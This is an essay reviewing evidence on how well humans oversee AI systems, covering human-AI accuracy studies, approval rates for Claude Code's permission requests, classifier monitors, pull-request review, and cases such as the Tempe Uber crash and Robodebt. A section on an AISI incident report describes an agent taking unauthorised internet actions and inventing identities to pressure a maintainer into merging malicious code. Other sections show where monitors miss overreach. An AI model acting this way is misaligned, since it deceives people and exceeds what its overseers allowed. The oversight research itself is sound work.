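Unlike a general warning, a red light shows doctors where to look. It works only if the other models detect the mistake, and they may detect errors that researchers inserted into one model's answer more easily than errors that all the models tend to make. The result still suggests that well-chosen information can help in a way that urging people to be careful cannot.

### Errors people catch and good advice they reject

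Doctors sometimes catch a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle, with and without help from a language model. The cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or invented content. They identified most of the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall when they had the model's help.

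This is encouraging because the errors were the model's own and fairly rare. But they may have been easy to spot. The cardiologists often called them mild, and some were as simple as assuming a patient's sex. The 6.5% figure also came from the cardiologists, so it leaves out any hallucination they did not recognise.

Evidence from real consultations is less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that an automatic classifier could barely distinguish clinical notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. So the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But the notes would also be hard to tell apart if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show how many errors they would have caught.

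Ignoring a machine can do harm too. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines "misuse" as relying on automation too much and "disuse" as neglecting it, often because of false alarms. It also stresses that people differ greatly in how they use automation, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

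A reviewer who distrusts everything is a poor overseer, even with a high catch rate, because users will look for ways around a reviewer who keeps blocking the system.

### Whether people improve on the machine

Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI both make a person working with it less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimated the combined effect of these two errors from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a human in the loop.

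On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people without AI. The results differed greatly between tasks.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
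| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because there were few such experiments. Most oversight consists of choosing between options anyway, such as approving or refusing a command.

The last two rows matter more for the structural case. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. The AI made 27 errors per 100 answers and the joint answers contained only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. In every 100 of the AI's answers, people introduced four more errors than they corrected.

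Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review would help least when the system is more capable than the reviewer, as the theory of capability gaps predicts. But the experiments were not designed to vary this gap, and tasks where AI does better than people may differ in other ways.

Newer AI has not changed the general pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Explanations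 from the AI, which had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

These averages don't settle whether a company should remove its reviewers. They measure accuracy, speed or quality across a set of tasks, few of which involve a failure as serious as a deleted database. A reviewer who makes a few correct answers wrong each day may still be worth keeping if they stop one disaster a year, a benefit that an experiment without disasters can't measure.

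### From short experiments to months of work

Most of these volunteers worked for no more than a few hours, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Professionals have reputations and licences to protect, and they can often take more time, ask a colleague or order another test. These differences probably make people perform worse in the laboratory than they would at work.

In other respects, the laboratory setting makes human monitors look better than they would in practice. The supposed AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations in the trials with trained doctors were wrong in half of the cases. People who see that many errors have good reason to become suspicious. They have far less reason to suspect a system that fails once in a thousand cases, and the low-prevalence results suggest they would catch a smaller share of its errors. A short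 experiment also ends before months of smooth operation can make people complacent or erode the skills they need for checking.

Klein and Feltmate describe a related tension in vigilance research. Experimenters need many false alarms to measure sensitivity reliably, so they design tasks that produce them, although real watchkeepers seldom raise any. Klein and Feltmate recommend using many methods, since each has its own weakness.

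A large Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, shows that results in practice can be quite different from those in the laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening might have caught, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

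This result is compatible with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. If the AI is usually right, its help on most mammograms can outweigh the cancers that readers miss because they trusted it. A screening service is concerned with the total number of cancers found, but a company that relies on a reviewer to stop an agent's one destructive command is much more concerned with the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, which the Swedish totals do not measure.

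## How people approve the actions of AI coding agents

Before changing Claude Code's default mode for most subscribers, Anthropic measured how often people would stop an agent's destructive command. Since August 2026, the default has been "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks the agent's commands instead of the user. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

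### One dangerous command per session

In the main experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

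The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow from these.

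| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added little more than half a percentage point to the classifier's rate. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Some of the commands the classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too.

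If the classifier and the person missed dangerous commands independently, the measured catch rates would imply that 9.5% get past both. The true figure was 10.4%, so assuming independence in a safety case would make the estimate only slightly too low here. Also assuming that the person catches 90% of dangerous commands would lower the estimate to 1.1%, a much larger error. A person who reviews only the commands the classifier allows might do even worse than these testers, because they would see dangerous commands even less often.

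However, real users may improve on the classifier's decisions more than the testers did. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. The person who made the request knows what they meant, but testers working on someone else's project have less of this knowledge, so the experiment could not show how much it helps.

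### Can 13.6% be right?

The testers had little reason to protect files in a test environment and might have refused the same command at work, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The result passes the easier version of the substitution test, because 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the command and replacing one with another would rarely have helped. It doesn't show that an expert working on their own project would do the same.

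The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% does not prove that people tired. Each tester met only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and only testers who had answered at least 50 requests could be in the later group. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to get that far. Suppose that throughout a session, careful testers stop 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones stop 5%. If 60% of the testers who meet the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17%. If only hasty testers meet it late, the late rate is 5%, although nobody has become less attentive. Approval fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and planting several commands in each session would test it.

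A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. The experiment has no false-alarm rate for either side, but in the earlier evaluation the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. So its advantage probably doesn't come from refusing almost everything.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when fewer requests interrupt it. Among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Anthropic also built the classifier that it compared with people. An outside safety company, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. The classifier missed 12% of them, or 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The announcement includes no outside check of the human figure.

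### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but the high rate is weak evidence of that because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Users' settings are better evidence that people avoid reviewing agents' actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

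Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

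This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. The safety systems flag all six in each mode, but they flag 95 manual sessions in total and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious too. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

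The grading could also favour auto mode. If the grading model overlooks the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will undercount the harm the classifier lets through. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that users' own rules allowed to run without an approval request. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. The 6.3% may therefore partly reflect commands that people chose not to review, as well as those they reviewed badly.

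### Requests and plans

Claude sometimes presents a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them.

A plan is easier to review than a permission request. It usually comes before the work begins, is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants. A permission request interrupts the work and may contain a command the user doesn't understand. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People respond differently to these two designs, which supports the modest form of the structural claim, that oversight degrades under present designs.

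Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so rejections don't show that they review plans well. Plans also probably deserve rejection more often than commands do. Nobody knows how many of the 61% of plans that users accept are dangerous. Researchers could find out by planting dangerous steps in plans. Reviewing plans also can't replace reviewing actions, because the agent makes many decisions after the user approves the plan. For example, a developer may approve a sensible plan to repair a program, and the agent may later decide to delete a folder, which the plan didn't mention.

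### Tests by outside researchers

Independent experiments have found higher catch rates, but on easier tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

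That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. But over a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, the requests described them in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Based on the low-prevalence effect alone, we would expect better detection under those conditions. Still, 12 of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

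Fatigue can't explain all of these approvals. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred only the other ten to them, including all seven that were out of bounds. These people had fewer requests to answer, yet they blocked 53.9%, no better than the group that reviewed every action. Some of the actions probably looked helpful. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

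Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether programmers notice errors in an agent's code. Each of 36 programmers did six short tasks with an agent, and in two of them the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

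More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A more skilled reviewer would therefore have helped, but even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects.

Noticing an error may also keep people alert only briefly. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an agent that fails once in a thousand actions will fail too rarely to keep its overseer alert.

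### What developers say they do

Unlike the experiments, surveys cover people working on their own projects, but they depend on honest and accurate answers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so people who were careful about code were not much more careful about actions.

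Knowing the risks did not make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how carefully they reviewed actions. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without close review. Comparing versions may give them something definite to check, although careful people may simply be more likely to do it.

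In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, they should catch far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The explanation may be that people must read a request to know it deserves a closer look, and those who click by habit don't read it.

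### When users interrupt

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve actions more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt more often. The extra interruptions may reflect a change of method rather than closer attention, since users who have turned approvals off can't refuse a bad action and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had.

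Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period. The staff may have watched less closely, or the agent may have given them fewer reasons to step in, and the count alone can't distinguish the two.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A user who often steers an agent back to the task may still miss a harmful command.

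Long tasks leave more time for such a command to pass unseen. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, using records of Claude Code use at client companies, defines supervision as low when the human is active for at most 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns but 83% of the longest 0.1%. The definition exaggerates the contrast, since a single typed instruction takes up a smaller share of a longer turn. A user may also be reading without typing.

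### Reviewing the finished code

Developers can also catch an agent's mistakes after it finishes, by reviewing its pull requests before anyone merges them into the main program. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how pull request review has changed in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before agents left detectable traces in these projects, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted the comments people left on specific lines of code in merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author had reviewed.

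In early 2024, reviewers made 3.96 comments per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 for pull requests with no detected use of AI and 1.44 for those with it. These figures exclude 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed stayed near 80% for those with no detected use of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

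People are therefore still reviewing most pull requests but leaving fewer comments per line, mostly because the pull requests are larger. The published totals imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600 where no AI was detected and 770 where it was, while the number of comments on each fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1. Naito's inequality describes this problem, in which the workload grows faster than the capacity to review it.

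Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read good code closely and have nothing to say. The line count also includes automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when it left traces, so the group without detected AI surely includes some AI-written code. But the decline was similar in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so new projects joining the sample don't fully explain it.

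Other data suggest that some AI-assisted code gets no outside review. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests from the same popular projects over the same period. Of the merged pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent, 79% received no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers use agents for easier tasks, which may need less review. Pull requests that agents submitted on their own nearly always received some human attention. These results differ so much from the review rates in the AI projects that neither set of results can represent open-source software in general.

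A recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests received a review. Of those, 58% were reviewed only by AI agents and 8% only by people. For human-written pull requests in the same projects, the figures were 53% and 25%. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or just worse code, and telling these apart would require counting the defects reviewers missed.

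## Accidents, incidents and fieldwork in organisations

Employers decide how many people watch a system, what those people can see and what happens to anyone who objects. Experimenters usually fix these conditions in advance, so much of the evidence about them comes from accident investigations, official inquiries and fieldwork.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's data and cameras.

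According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash.

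Vasquez was looking down. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put it. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

A different operator might well have been watching the road, so by the substitution test this looks like an individual failure. But Uber had made the test drive depend on one person's attention. Until autumn 2017, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the Uber system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated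 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Her record gave them little reason to check. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a performance award and no reprimands. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its ban on phones. It usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so there may have been many more.

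The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but that is only part of the explanation. The show was already streaming before the car reached a public road, so the car's driving that night could not have made her complacent enough to start it, although her 73 earlier trips might have. Uber's rules made using a phone while driving grounds for dismissal, but that didn't stop her either, and a penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught.

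When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes support the modest structural claim that the old design degraded oversight and a better one was available. They also made testing more expensive, because each car again needed two employees. At the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was limiting its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

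### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

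The criminal case focused on Vasquez. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that without a second employee in the car, a crash had only been a matter of time. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone.

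Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the crash to illustrate a pattern she had found in earlier accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology, which people continue to regard as sound.

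The description fits Vasquez only in part. The brakes and steering worked, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she bore some responsibility. But managers had decided to remove the second operator and not to watch the recordings, and the criminal case did not address those decisions. Uber faced some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona. A law professor told Wamsley that the prosecutor's decision did not exonerate the company.

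Operators don't always take the blame. Elish's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before investigators have finished.

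This makes accident reports harder to use as evidence. Reports that classify failures as "human error" will understate how many came from working conditions. A company that can blame the operator also has less reason to change those conditions. Green similarly argues that human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms.

### Officials who could not challenge the system

Vasquez had the authority to take control of the car at any moment, but officials who saw problems in Australia's Robodebt scheme could not get their superiors to act. The scheme began with pilots in 2015. It compared welfare recipients' benefits with their tax records and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, whereas Robodebt calculated debts automatically by averaging a person's income over time.

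Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the income evenly over the whole year, so the person appears to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when they reported no income. The calculation then produces a debt that the person doesn't owe.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, an assistant director in the responsible department objected that the proposal was going ahead without testing. Other public servants told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. A later inquiry by the public service commission, described in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their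 way' and broke rules* (2024), found that senior leaders were intimidating and that staff often saw criticism as delaying government policy. The inquiry found "little evidence" that anyone had asked whether averaging was the right thing to do.

The usual structural explanations do not fit this case well. The errors were common, and anyone who understood the averaging method could see how they arose, so no capability gap kept officials from recognising the fault. But the failure still passes the substitution test, because a better trained official in the same post would have faced the same leaders. More skilled or attentive reviewers would not have fixed it, since the organisation did not act on what some of them already knew.

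Reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits affair also lacked information. An algorithm flagged people as possible fraudsters, and a civil servant had to review each case. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the civil servant received no explanation of why the system had given a high risk score. The system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. A reviewer who saw only the score could not tell whether nationality had raised it, and so might assume that the family had done something suspicious instead of discounting the score.

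### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Even when an agent keeps full records, its overseer may not know which part to check. Passi and Singh (2026) studied this problem in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, by observing a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents such as Claude Code perform ordinary research tasks. They examine the results and records after each run instead of watching the agents continuously.

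In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged them across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin and the scientists first counted the run as a success. They found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

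Another error would have been difficult to find even while the agent was working. The task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as a step or a pause on the ground. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could check for mistakes quickly by looking at a graph of the leg movements, because a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. But the programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs on the graph still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment.

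From this fieldwork and earlier research, Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its actions, including the intermediate steps;
- control over its permissions, tools and direction;
- intervention in time to stop or repair a failure.

They argue that companies concentrate on intervention, which depends on the other three, because it is easier to add a pause button or an approval request than to explain clearly what an agent has done. More records do not necessarily help. In one example they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. Anyone checking the answer in the log would have had to read about as much text as a research paper contains.

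A wrong method initially got past the laboratory's scientists, even though they were experts whose job was to find the agents' mistakes. Most users have less time and less reason to check. But the scientists found the error once they examined the procedure, which counts against the claim that no reviewer could catch such failures. Passi and Singh describe a few cases from one laboratory and do not report how many errors its staff caught or missed.

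Passi and Singh's framework also leaves out the kind of failure seen in the Tempe crash, where Vasquez knew the route, had a clear view of the road and could have taken control in time, but wasn't paying attention. Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe that failure better because they include self-control and the right intentions. Passi and Singh do ask employers to give overseers time, training, authority and expertise, and to share responsibility with the companies that build the agents so that it doesn't all fall on the user.

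### A maintainer who refused

People sometimes stop a capable agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access enabled and without the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

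AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A more capable agent might have persuaded the maintainer or hidden the code better.

AISI's own oversight was slower. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the exercise as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

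The maintainer had several advantages over a developer who approves an agent's commands. The code came from a stranger, and the maintainer was not waiting on it for their own work. The maintainer lost little by refusing, and the code stayed out of the project until someone approved it. These differences may explain the success just as well as the maintainer's skill does, but one refusal isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

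### Can good organisation overcome structural risk?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Elish recounts, workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open, and valves left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. The control room had no direct display of the relevant water level, and operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

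Perrow called this a "normal accident", meaning that it followed from the nature of the system, even if such accidents are rare. The plant was complex, so small faults could combine in ways nobody had foreseen. It was also tightly coupled, so each fault quickly led to the next, with little slack to recover. Perrow thought these properties make conflicting demands on an organisation, because people on the spot need to improvise to handle complexity but follow central instructions exactly to handle tight coupling.

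Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, think organisations can meet both demands. In Reason's account of this research, these organisations follow a normal hierarchy in routine work but hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency. They expect errors, train staff to recognise them and treat each failure as a possible sign of a wider problem.

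Perrow's theory allows accidents to be rare, so years with few accidents do not refute it. But the theory is hard to test, because its supporters can call any accident normal and its critics can answer that the organisation was not reliable enough. The Tempe crash does not settle the dispute, because Uber's testing division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and so could not show what a highly reliable organisation could achieve.

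Perrow's idea of coupling helps explain why the maintainer could succeed where Uber's operator failed. The car's design left the operator about a second to react after the system recognised the danger, whereas the maintainer could take as long as they wanted to examine the malicious code. A company can loosen the coupling of an AI agent by delaying its actions or making them reversible, which gives an ordinary reviewer more time to notice a mistake. The habits of an aircraft carrier's crew may be harder to copy. Crews can learn the weaknesses of equipment that stays in service for years, while an AI company may replace its model within months, and AISI's experience shows how quickly a reasonable judgment about risk can become outdated.

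### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

To calculate the share of errors that overseers catch, investigators need to count the errors caught as well as those missed. Suppose they have records of 20 accidents in which an overseer missed an error. Those records would be the same whether overseers had caught 1,980 similar errors, a catch rate of 99%, or only five, a rate of 20%.

People rarely record the cases where oversight succeeds. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians during tests, but the NTSB's report does not record how often they had to take over to avoid one. The maintainer's refusal became public because AISI happened to be investigating the agent that had sent the code. Other maintainers may turn away malicious contributions without anyone reporting it.

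Knowing the outcome also makes the mistake look more obvious than it was. When Uber removed the second operator, managers had a new tablet that simplified that operator's work, and they thought one person could do both jobs. After Herzberg's death, the decision seems reckless. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin warns that courts can infer from an accident that someone must have failed to take a precaution. He thinks the problem is worse with AI because even developers often cannot explain why a system failed, which leaves a court with little but the outcome to judge by.

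Investigators can reduce this bias by testing what people could have known and done. The NTSB, for example, checked the operator's line of sight and calculated how quickly an attentive driver could have stopped. These tests support its conclusion that the crash was avoidable, but they don't show how many other operators would have been attentive on their 74th trip.

Htin proposes that companies using AI report major failures and near misses to a central database. The database would record some of the cases where oversight succeeded and show which kinds of failure recur. It would still leave out errors that an overseer missed and that caused no visible harm, because nobody would know to report them.

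## Studies of skill loss among people who use AI

A reviewer can only catch errors they know how to recognise, and that ability may depend on doing the kind of work the system has taken over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automation have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider several explanations and build up knowledge, so they become worse at judging the system's work. This is what "oversight degrades the overseer" means. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators in 1983, and researchers have recently begun to test it on doctors, programmers and students who use AI.

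If the argument is right, skill loss makes oversight fail structurally, but more slowly than approval fatigue does. If a company replaced a developer whose skills had faded, a new developer in good practice would catch more errors at first, but might be no better after a year or two in the same job.

### Lost, never learned or not used

Writers often use the word "deskilling" for three different effects. Suppose a developer approves a coding agent's faulty change to a payment system. The developer may have lost the skill needed to find the fault. They may have learned to program with AI and never acquired it. Or they may have the skill but not have used it because they trusted the agent.

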